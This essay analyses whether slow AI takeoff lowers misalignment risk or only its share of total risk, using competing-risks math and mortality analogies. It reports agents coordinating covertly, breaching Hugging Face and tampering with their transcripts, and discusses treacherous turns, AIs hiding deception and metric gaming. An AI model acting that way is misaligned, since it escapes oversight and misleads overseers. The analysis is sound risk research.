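# Whether slow AI takeoff lowers misalignment risk or only its share of total AI risk

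## What takeoff speed means and two ways to measure a risk

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect this to take years often say that a slow takeoff makes misalignment less of a worry. Misalignment means that AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, and misalignment risk is the chance that this causes a catastrophe.

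"Less of a worry" can mean that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe, for instance because engineers see failures in weak systems and correct them before strong systems arrive. It can also mean that misalignment makes up a smaller share of the total danger from AI, because a slow takeoff gives wars, terrorism and other AI dangers more time to develop. Both can be true, but the share can fall even if misalignment remains just as likely to cause a catastrophe.

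People draw practical conclusions from the ambiguous version of the claim. Scott Alexander reasons in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should work on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more they should work on steering government and corporate policy. That advice would suit a world in which misalignment has become unlikely, but also one in which misalignment is as likely as ever and other AI risks have grown.

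### Two clocks for a takeoff

Matthew Barnett collected definitions of takeoff in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because he often found, when he asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff, that they meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Most of the argument since then has used one of two measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares them.

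In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time AI takes to go from human-level to superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It is hard to say when a takeoff starts and ends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, observes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

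Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and to double in four it has to grow about 19 percent a year. Such a takeoff is slow only compared with one in which output jumps from ordinary growth to doubling within a year.

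The two measures can give different results for the same course of events. Sarma and colleagues point to the case where capabilities advance rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them, so that takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure but has no visible effect on the economy. Conversely, steady technical progress can leave the economy almost untouched until just before AI dominates it, as the forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.2 percent of world output and grows tenfold each year, while everything else grows 3 percent. World output rises by about 5 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 145 percent in the third. It does not double over any four-year period before that third year, so the takeoff counts as "fast" on Christiano's test, although the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout. If the sector had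 tripled each year instead, the takeoff would have counted as "slow".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast view, doubts that output is worth watching. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he says he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He thinks regulation and institutional habit keep weaker AI systems from changing the economy much, until a system arrives that can get around them.

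From here on, a slow takeoff is one that lasts years or more and in which AI starts transforming the economy before it far exceeds human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, or reaches AI far beyond human ability while the economy still looks ordinary. The definition of "slow" uses both duration and economic effect. It covers the longer part of what Bostrom calls moderate, but excludes a takeoff that runs for years hidden inside a lab, because most arguments that a slow takeoff is safer depend on outsiders being able to see it.

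### Slow is neither continuous nor late

Progress is continuous if there are no large sudden jumps between one system and the next, but continuous progress can be fast or slow. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within a year after that. This forecast has no sudden jumps, yet AI goes from a useful tool to something beyond any human in about four years.

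*slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a smooth takeoff would, on average, be somewhat faster in calendar time, because the AI that exists at each stage helps build more AI. Continuity by itself also doesn't guarantee much warning. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but adds that it existed one hour earlier. His point is that one can always find a precursor in hindsight, whether or not it gave anyone time to act.

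Takeoff speed is also separate from timelines, the question of when human-level AI arrives. A slow takeoff could begin next year, and a fast one could begin in 2070. Sarma and colleagues think that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very early and very powerful AI, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Christiano has written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky calls this disingenuous. He agrees that weak AI changes the world earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but says that people who hold the slow view usually expect superintelligence later, so the big impacts also come later as measured from today. Someone who finds a slow takeoff reassuring may therefore be reassured because they expect it to happen late.

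### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe AI progress over the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". By late 2026, several companies were using AI for much of their own research. The paper reports Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. There are signs that this steady period is ending. Three of the four capability metrics in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

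People now argue about an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether one happens depends largely on the returns to research effort, which economists of research call *r*. If *r* is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* is above 1, each improvement leads to a quicker one. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though the plausible range extends below 1 for two of them. If AI took over all AI research and nothing else got in the way, then with values like these each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster than today after roughly a year and a half. Because this acceleration is smooth, the takeoff would be continuous, and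 probably fast. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but are likely approaching it.

In the autumn METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study conducted inside Anthropic. It found that as of October 2026 the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Dean Ball of OpenAI quotes the study in *Iron Makes Iron*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. After reading the study, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Christiano, for years the leading voice for slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very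 soon. He thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030.

Sceptics remain, and some object to METR's study itself because Anthropic redacted much of the data. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that there isn't one. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's reasons are that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process and that diminishing returns mean each further speed-up takes more compute and money. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them, and concludes that the slower of the two limits the pace of progress. *AI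 Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) considers the physical world. In its model, superintelligence gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times where the remaining problems are easy, because even random choice soon finds something useful. Where they are hard, intelligence helps more, but the AI needs experiments, which take time.

It is still unclear whether takeoff will be slow or fast. World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so Christiano's test can't be applied yet. Any estimate of how dangerous AI is has to allow for both speeds.

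### Four sources of catastrophe

Misalignment is one of four ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents, without being asked, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

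Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps carry out, as when a terrorist has an AI design a virus. In an accident, neither the person nor the system intends harm. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid might overload a line and burn it out because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural risk is harm from competition and incentives, with no single party at fault. If one state could use AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals would have a reason to strike first, which could start a war that no government wanted and no AI system planned.

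A real catastrophe could have more than one of these sources. For example, a company in a race might release a system it had not tested properly, and the system might then seize control of something it should not. To compare the sources, we have to assign each catastrophe to just one, and the natural rule is to choose whatever did the damage. In this example the system's aims did the damage, so the case counts as misalignment, even though the race made it more likely.

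### Absolute risk and share

The absolute risk from a source is the probability that it causes a catastrophe over a stated period. Its share is that probability divided by the sum over all four sources:

$$\text{share of misalignment} = \frac{p_{\text{misalignment}}}{p_{\text{misalignment}} + p_{\text{misuse}} + p_{\text{accident}} + p_{\text{structural}}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that takeoff is slow and the probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 are 6 percent from misalignment, 3 from misuse, 1 from accidents and 2 from structural risk. These sum to 12 percent, so misalignment's share is half. That share is roughly the chance that misalignment was the cause, given that a catastrophe happened, but not exactly, because the sources can overlap. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11.5 percent. The gap between this and the 12 percent sum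 is small, but it grows with larger probabilities, and the sum can exceed 100 percent.

We can't tell from misalignment's share of total risk how likely a catastrophe is. Dividing all four numbers by a hundred would leave that share at one half but make a misalignment catastrophe a hundred times less likely. The share can fall because misalignment catastrophes have become less likely or because other catastrophes have become more likely.

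There is one more distinction to draw, and it cuts across this one. The 6 percent above is conditional: it is the risk if takeoff is slow. Someone who does not know how fast takeoff will be has an overall risk too, which averages over the possibilities:

$$P(M) = P(\text{slow})\,P(M \mid \text{slow}) + P(\text{fast})\,P(M \mid \text{fast})$$

Suppose the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, *M*, is 20 percent if takeoff is fast and 6 percent if it is slow, and the chance of a slow takeoff is 70 percent. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20, or 10.2 percent. More than half of that comes from fast takeoffs, though they are less likely. If new evidence raises the chance of a slow takeoff to 90 percent, the overall risk falls to 7.4 percent, which is a good reason to worry less. But the risk given each kind of takeoff has not changed, so for anyone who already assumed a slow takeoff, the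 risk is still 6 percent.

So the claim that slow takeoff lowers misalignment risk compares the 6 with the 20, and news that takeoff will probably be slow is reassuring only to the extent that the comparison holds. Even if it does hold, slowing a takeoff down might not bring the 20 towards the 6. If takeoffs are slow in worlds where AI is hard to improve, AI probably also arrives later in those worlds, which gives safety researchers more years to prepare. Some of the difference between the two numbers would then come from the later arrival, and a government that only slowed a takeoff already under way would not get that part of the reduction.

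## How misalignment's share can fall while its probability does not

To follow misalignment's share, we can lump the other three sources together. Write $p_m$ for the probability of a misalignment catastrophe and $p_o$ for the combined probability of catastrophes from misuse, accidents and structural risk. Then

$$\text{share} = \frac{p_m}{p_m + p_o}$$

Since only the ratio of the two numbers matters, a fall in the share can come from a change in either one.

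The first row of the table below is a fast takeoff, which serves as the baseline. The other four rows are slow takeoffs, each based on a different guess about the effects of slowness. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Misalignment | Other sources | Total | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Slow, and engineers fix early failures | 8% | 5% | 13% | 62% |
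| Slow, and only the other dangers grow | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Slow, and every danger grows | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Slow, and every danger halves | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 80% |

We can't tell from misalignment's share of total AI risk how much misalignment risk has changed, or in which direction, unless we also know the total. If a slow takeoff cuts the share from 80 to 50 percent, the probability of a misalignment catastrophe could have stayed at 20 percent or risen to 25. In the scenario where engineers fix early failures, misalignment risk drops by more than half, but the share falls only to 62 percent. If every risk halves, the share doesn't change.

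Misalignment risk is the total AI risk multiplied by misalignment's share of it. If the share drops from 80 to 50 percent, misalignment risk falls only if the total grows by less than a factor of 1.6. In this example, where the total starts at 25 percent, it would have to stay below 40 percent. Above that, misalignment is more likely than before, even though it makes up a smaller share of the total.

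### The same arithmetic in death statistics

Epidemiologists have the same problem with causes of death. When they have counts of deaths but know little else about a population, they sometimes use the proportional mortality ratio, which compares the fraction of deaths due to one cause with the fraction in another group. According to *An approach to adjust standardized mortality ratios for competing cause of death*, this ratio gives no information on the total force of mortality, meaning how fast people are dying overall. If cancer accounts for an unusually small fraction of the deaths at a factory, the work might protect against cancer, or it might increase deaths from other causes.

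We can correct for this by accounting for total risk. The paper cites a result by Decouflé and colleagues, who showed that multiplying a cause's proportional mortality ratio by the mortality ratio for all causes gives roughly the mortality ratio for that cause. In the scenario where only the other dangers grow, misalignment's share falls to 0.625 of its fast-takeoff value and total risk rises to 1.6 times its fast-takeoff value. The product is 1, so misalignment risk has not changed.

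During the pandemic, cancer's share of US deaths fell even though its death rate barely changed. *Mortality trends in the United States in recent years* (Tabassum, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) gives age-adjusted death rates per 100,000 people. The cancer rate was 146.2 in 2019 and 146.6 in 2021, while the rate for all causes rose from 715.3 to 879.7, with COVID-19 accounting for 104.1 in 2021. Cancer's share of the total therefore fell from 20.4 to 16.7 percent, which did not mean that cancer treatment had improved. By 2024, after the pandemic had receded, provisional figures put the cancer rate slightly lower, at 143.2, but cancer's share had risen back to 19.3 percent.

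A change in ranking is just as ambiguous. *Transitions From Heart Disease to Cancer as the Leading Cause of Death* (Harding, Sloan and colleagues, 2018) reports that heart disease has been the leading cause of death in the US since 1910, but that cancer has recently overtaken it in many states. It divides the heart disease death rate by the cancer death rate, and that ratio falls whether fewer people die of heart disease or more die of cancer.

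A slow takeoff that brings wars and engineered pandemics would lower misalignment's share of total AI risk even if its probability stayed the same, just as COVID-19 lowered cancer's share of deaths. Demographers can look up the total number of deaths, but nobody can look up the total probability of an AI catastrophe, so people who give a share for misalignment have to estimate the total separately. If they leave it out, their listeners will probably assume the total they already believed.

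### When another catastrophe comes first

The absolute probability can mislead too, as the COVID figures also show. Tabassum and colleagues note that some people who would have died of other causes in later years died early in the pandemic instead, and that this may explain why cancer death rates now appear to be below their pre-pandemic level. Those people's cancers had not become any less deadly, but COVID-19 killed the patients first.

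AI catastrophes are what statisticians call competing risks, because one can prevent the others or change their chances. If a war destroys industrial civilisation in the third year of a takeoff, no AI system can seize control in the eighth. So a rise in the other dangers can lower the probability of a misalignment catastrophe even if no one has made AI systems safer.

To see how large the effect is, we need the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Assume that each source has a constant hazard, that the sources are independent, and that the first catastrophe rules out any other. Then

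$$P_m = \frac{h_m}{h_m + h_o}\left(1 - e^{-(h_m + h_o)T}\right)$$

Here $P_m$ is the probability that misalignment causes a catastrophe within $T$ years, $h_m$ is the yearly hazard from misalignment, $h_o$ is the combined yearly hazard from all other sources, and $e$ is about 2.718. The part in brackets is the probability that some catastrophe happens within $T$ years. The fraction in front is misalignment's share, the chance that misalignment caused the catastrophe if one happens.

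*Solution to Exercise E2.1* (2021), a worked answer for a statistics course, derives the formula for two independent causes. The chance of reaching time $t$ without any catastrophe is $e^{-(h_m+h_o)t}$. If none has happened before, misalignment causes a catastrophe in a short stretch of time with probability $h_m$ times the length of the stretch. Multiplying this probability by the chance of reaching that stretch, then adding up all the stretches from 0 to $T$, gives $P_m$.

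Now hold misalignment's hazard at 2 percent a year for ten years and let the hazard from other sources rise:

| Yearly hazard from other sources | Yearly hazard from misalignment | Probability of a misalignment catastrophe in ten years | Probability of any catastrophe in ten years | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17.3% | 26% | 67% |
| 5% | 2% | 14.4% | 50% | 29% |
| 18% | 2% | 8.6% | 86% | 10% |

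When the other hazard rises from 1 to 5 percent a year, the probability of a misalignment catastrophe falls from 17.3 to 14.4 percent, even though AI systems are as likely to cause a catastrophe at any given moment as before. Engineers have not learned or fixed anything, and the total risk of catastrophe has about doubled.

Of a thousand hypothetical worlds that each go through the decade, about 20 have a misalignment catastrophe in the first year, whether the other hazard is 1 percent or 5 percent. By the start of the tenth year, about 760 worlds are still intact if the other hazard is 1 percent and about 530 if it is 5 percent. Misalignment destroys roughly 15 worlds that year in the first case and 10 in the second, because fewer worlds are left in the second.

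Over ten years, the chance that another catastrophe comes first lowers misalignment's probability only modestly unless the other dangers are enormous. To halve misalignment's probability this way, the other hazard has to be about 18 percent a year, which makes the chance of some catastrophe within the decade 86 percent. Few people who find a slow takeoff reassuring have such a high total risk in mind. If misalignment's probability fell only because other catastrophes came first, total risk must have risen. If misalignment's probability and total risk both fell over the same period, then (with constant hazards) misalignment's hazard must have fallen too, because a lower total risk leaves more worlds intact and exposed to misalignment for longer.

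The effect becomes large over long periods. With the same hazards over 75 years, raising the other hazard from 1 to 5 percent cuts the probability of a misalignment catastrophe from 60 to 28 percent. By then some catastrophe is close to certain, so the probability of a misalignment catastrophe nearly equals its share and is misleading in the same way. A constant hazard over 75 years isn't realistic, and the hazard might well fall as engineers learn. Still, this problem affects forecasts "by 2100" more than forecasts for the next decade.

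Medicine has an extreme version of this, because everyone dies once. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out that if an exposure causes extra cancer deaths in a group that researchers follow until everyone has died, deaths from other causes must fall. Suppose 250 of 1,000 workers would have died of cancer without the exposure, and the exposure raises this to 300. Deaths from other causes then fall from 750 to 700, and a researcher who counted only those would think the exposure was good for people.

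Nouri, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2020) found the effect in patients in *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling*. They analysed data on 629 men with HIV for up to 15 years after infection and recorded which came first: AIDS, another serious disease, or death from an unrelated cause. Age over 40 at diagnosis affected the risk of AIDS as the first event only indirectly, because more of the older men got another disease first, not because being older protected them from AIDS.

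Their paper also recommends comparing hazards to study what causes a disease, and using the probability that takes competing events into account to predict what will probably happen to a patient. Applied to AI, this means that someone who wants to know whether a slow takeoff makes AI systems safer should look at how it changes $h_m$. Someone who wants to know how likely humanity is to lose control to misaligned AI should look at $P_m$. The claim that failures get seen and corrected in a slow takeoff is about $h_m$, so a lower $P_m$ is only indirect evidence for it.

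The independence assumption is the weakest part of this argument. One disease can speed up another, and Nouri and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which can hasten the progression to AIDS. AI dangers probably interact as well. A military crisis could push governments to deploy systems without proper testing, which would raise misalignment's hazard, whereas a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus might lead to strict regulation that lowers it. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains that independence lets us work out how likely one cause would be in a hypothetical world with no other causes. For a misalignment hazard of 2 percent a year over ten years, that probability is 18.1 percent. Without independence, the number can't be interpreted as a probability. The scenario in which "only the other dangers grow"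 is therefore an idealisation. It still shows that the share can fall by itself, but a real slow takeoff that made wars more likely would probably change misalignment's hazard too.

### Where one category ends and another begins

Shares also change when people redraw the categories. In *Burden of suicide presented as one of the leading causes of death*, Gjertsen, Bruzzone and Griffiths (2019) used two groupings to rank the causes of the same 4.9 million deaths in the European Union in 2014. When they grouped all circulatory diseases together, that group was the leading cause, with 37.1 percent of deaths. When they split the large groups into specific diseases, the leading cause was stroke and related diseases, with 8.5 percent. Suicide was 1.2 percent of deaths both times, but it ranked eleventh on one list and fifteenth on the other.

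For AI, the category that matters most is gradual loss of control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden takeover or AI systems coordinating to seize power. They think economies and states serve people reasonably well today largely because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human workers, that need goes away. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and companies that gain from the change can spend money to shape policy and public opinion in its favour. In the worst case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

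Whether this counts as misalignment depends on the definition. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. Their scenario is misalignment in that sense. But they also write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient to prevent it. The scenario could occur even if every AI system did just what its owner asked, in which case the harm would be structural.

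Other authors have put it in different places:

- *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists loss of control among systemic risks, but one of the sources it quotes describes loss of control as a misalignment between the AI and both its operator and society.
- *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives gradual loss of control a category of its own. It describes the risk as unintentional and says that it arises from many AI systems embedded in society, with no single agent or event behind it.
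- Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts by the path to the catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An "accumulative" one builds up from smaller disruptions until some trigger causes a collapse. The path can include misinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance, which are partly misuse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' versions of these scenarios. The amount of probability affected when the category changes depends on how plausible one finds the scenarios.

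Comparisons of slow and fast takeoffs depend heavily on whether misalignment includes gradual loss of control, which needs time and so belongs mostly to slow takeoffs. In the earlier example of a fast takeoff, the risk was 20 percent from misalignment and 5 percent from everything else. Suppose that in a slow takeoff the risk of a sudden takeover by misaligned AI falls to 12 percent, the risk of gradual loss of control is 8 percent, and the other dangers stay at 5. The total is 25 percent at either speed. If gradual loss of control counts as misalignment, misalignment risk is still 20 percent and its share of the total is still 80. If it counts as structural risk, misalignment risk has fallen from 20 to 12 percent and its share from 80 to 48. Checking the absolute risk instead of the share doesn't help, because the classification changes both. Two people could therefore agree on every probability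 and still disagree about whether a slow takeoff lowers misalignment risk.

The rule for assigning a single cause can shift the numbers in the same way. Official death statistics attribute each death only to its underlying cause, which Gjertsen and colleagues explain is the disease or injury that started the chain of events. The rule exists because the best way to prevent a death is to stop the chain where it starts. Ahmad, Cisewski and colleagues (2021) report in *Provisional Mortality Data* that COVID-19 was an underlying or contributing cause of 377,883 US deaths in 2020, or 11.3 percent of all deaths, and the underlying cause of 345,323, or 10.3 percent.

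If a company in a race releases an untested system that seizes control, the race started the chain of events, so the death-certificate rule would classify the catastrophe as structural risk instead of misalignment. For COVID-19, the choice of rule changed the share by one percentage point. For AI, the choice could change misalignment's share much more, because competitive pressure might contribute to most misalignment catastrophes.

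If we classify each case by what caused the damage, a gradual loss of control counts as misalignment when the AI systems are misaligned, and as structural risk when they do what their owners ask and people lose influence anyway. Some cases will stay unclear. If a police department tells an AI system to reduce reported crime, and the system does so by making crimes harder to report, it has followed the instruction but not the intention. That is misalignment under this rule, but a department under pressure to show results might keep using the system.

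## The case that slow takeoff lowers misalignment risk

People who make this case think a slow takeoff lowers the absolute risk of a misalignment catastrophe, whatever its effect on the risk of war or terrorism. They expect AI systems to go wrong in small ways before any system can go wrong fatally, and they expect people to use the time in between.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out an early version of this argument in a short essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI safety: Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020) reports that all five seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought developers would probably fix problems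 as they came up, a reason Christiano and Gleave also mentioned.

### Better-informed research, and more of it

Safety researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take, so much of their current work may not apply to it. A slow takeoff would give them a period in which they could see roughly what they were dealing with. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make safety work done in that period several times more valuable.

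The field has already had one surprise of this kind. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 forum post, quotes Jan Leike's account of it. A few years earlier, the likely path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) seemed to be agents that learned from scratch by playing games and knew little about human values. Language models came next, and they start out knowing a lot about what people care about, which Leike thinks makes alignment much easier. Anyone who had spent those years working on game-playing agents would have prepared for the wrong kind of system.

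Hanson draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same premise. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Hanson thinks most effort is ineffective until there is a concrete design to work on. He would have about a hundred people pay attention to the problem and save the remaining resources for later. But he expected human-level AI to be centuries away, which made it seem that little would be lost by waiting.

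Shah has a more specific reason to think later systems will be easier to study. A narrow image classifier can rely on odd features that happen to work on its training pictures. He expects systems trained on a wide range of tasks to rely more on concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception, because those are useful for almost every task. A researcher might then find a part of the network that responds when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. Shah calls this expectation raw intuition, and he applies it to systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as humans, but not to all systems beyond that level.

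Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second reason is that many more people would work on safety. If the danger looked imminent, they think, public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of work might grow to "perhaps hundreds of times" what people had done before. Gleave similarly guessed in his interview that hundreds of times more people would naturally work on the problem nearer the time. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a thousand people can't do in a month everything that ten people could do in a decade. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this but expect the quantity of good work to outweigh it. A slower takeoff also leaves more time for work that has to happen in sequence. They don't estimate how much the extra work would lower the probability of catastrophe. A hundred times as much research would surely not make a catastrophe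 a hundred times less likely, since the easiest discoveries would come early.

Their third reason is that a slow takeoff probably leaves many organisations with advanced AI, because developers license copies and competitors have time to catch up. That would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, and no single system's failure would decide the outcome. It would also reduce the danger of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is unclear whether having many powerful AI systems is better overall.

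Cotton-Barratt and Ord value slowness enough to question a common view about AI modelled on the brain. Safety researchers had argued against such a system because it would be hard to understand and control. They point out that its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself, and suggest that perhaps we should prefer it for that reason.

### Failures that people survive

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah first argues that a gradual takeoff allows people to correct AI systems while they are in use. He expects systems to fail in ways that don't kill everyone before they fail in ways that do. This makes later systems safer only if a weak system shows the flaw, its developers recognise it and fix the cause instead of the symptom, and the fix keeps working as systems get stronger.

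A gradual takeoff gives developers more chances to find and correct flaws. Shah contrasts AI that goes from twice human ability to three times and then four times with AI that goes from twice to 10,000 times. If each generation were one and a half times as capable as the last, it would take about twenty generations to get from twice human ability to 10,000 times. Developers could then learn from a flaw that first appears in the third generation before they build the tenth. With a single jump, they may have no chance to correct any system after the first one that shows the flaw.

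Shah expected people to disagree most about whether developers would fix the cause. Others expect developers to patch the surface problem and redeploy, citing techniques in which engineers use large amounts of computing power to find whatever seems to work. Shah instead points to the large amount of fairness research that followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using those systems in the meantime, which he thinks was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

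Bergal asked Shah what would happen if nobody recognised the failures, perhaps because the AI was hiding them. Shah replied that he can hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, since they would otherwise switch it off, and that he would be very surprised if nobody had already seen an AI deceive people in a harmless case. He admitted that he had no particular argument for why an AI couldn't hide such deception successfully. Christiano said that seeing a system carry out a treacherous turn without doing great damage would change his mind and make him more worried. Both therefore expect some warning, and their optimism depends on getting it.

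Competition might push developers to continue despite the danger. Shah thinks this pressure is weaker than people suppose, because a company or state that destroyed humanity would also destroy itself. He argues that racing slightly faster brings a little more power and a slightly higher chance of extinction, so it isn't in any competitor's interest. He would worry more if some developers didn't believe the danger was real, or if being slightly ahead could bring a decisive advantage. He expects a gradual takeoff to bring only small shifts in the balance of power, with no clear finish line.

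Gleave has less confidence in the developers. He said that AI researchers seemed almost obsessed with flashy results, paid too little attention to reliability, and probably wouldn't focus on it until they faced strong outside pressure. Even aeronautical engineers, who have very high safety standards, have accidents with early designs. Bergal identifies this as a major disagreement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Her impression is that its researchers expect human-level AI to arrive fast, possibly suddenly, and think developers will have incentives to work around problems and redeploy. Such incentives would undermine the case even in a slow takeoff.

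### Help from AI and from governments

Each generation of AI might help align the next. The 2023 forum post gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. The idea rests on three claims: that building an AI that helps with alignment research is much easier than solving alignment, that checking such research is much easier than doing it, and that the helper needs only narrow abilities. If a system is too weak to be dangerous and can help make a slightly stronger one safe, the stronger one can help with its successor, and so on. Christiano's modest goal for each step is to leave the next generation of AI systems, which will be better informed and more intelligent than we are, in at least as good a position as people are in now.

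Using each AI system to help align the next depends more on continuous progress than on time. If AI progress speeds up because AI does the research, the AIs helping with alignment work faster too. A large jump in capability would undermine this approach, because the old system might not be capable enough to help align the new one. The approach could also fail without a jump, once people can no longer tell good alignment research from research that only looks good.

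Governments, by contrast, need calendar time. They usually respond to problems after seeing them, and then have to draft, agree and enforce rules. According to the forum post, the most useful period for this lies between the deployment of very powerful systems and the deployment of AGI. Sam Altman's 2023 essay on OpenAI's strategy, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, likewise says that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and regulate. Rules could lower misalignment risk, for instance if a safety test revealed dangerous abilities and governments made every developer stop. They could also lower the risks of misuse and accidents, perhaps leaving misalignment's share of total AI risk unchanged.

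### What Shah's numbers imply

Shah guessed that, without further effort from longtermists (people who give special weight to the far future), there was about a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction by working against people. But if the most powerful AI went from below human level to far beyond any human within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70 percent, "maybe more". He was much less certain of the 70 percent than of his other estimates because he found it hard to picture such a world.

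We can use these figures to work out the risk in a gradual takeoff, if we also choose a probability for a sudden jump. Suppose it is 10 percent, a weight that serves only as an illustration. If *x* is the risk in a gradual takeoff, then

$$0.10 = 0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90 \times x$$

which gives an *x* of about 3 percent. A jump would then be about twenty times as dangerous as a gradual takeoff. It would also account for 7 of the 10 percentage points of total risk, although it happens only one time in ten.

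The result depends heavily on the inputs. When AI Impacts asked Shah how likely things were to go well, he first said 80 to 90 percent, then settled on about 90. The table shows the risk in a gradual takeoff for both ends of that range, keeping the risk after a jump at 70 percent.

| Chance of a sudden jump | Gradual-takeoff risk if overall risk is 10% | Gradual-takeoff risk if overall risk is 20% |
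|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 10% | 3% | 14% |
| 14% | 0.2% | 12% |

If the overall risk is 10 percent, the probability of a jump can't be above about 14 percent, because the risk from jumps alone would then exceed 10 percent. So anyone who accepts both of Shah's estimates has to agree with him that a jump is quite unlikely. Someone who agrees with him about the risk from each kind of takeoff but puts the chance of a jump at 30 percent instead of 10 should put the overall risk at about 23 percent.

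The 3 and 70 percent figures are absolute risks. Each is the probability of a misalignment catastrophe over the whole transition, so it already includes any extra danger from a gradual takeoff lasting longer. According to a transcript note, Shah was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. A higher estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would therefore lower misalignment's share of total risk but give no reason to change the 3 percent figure.

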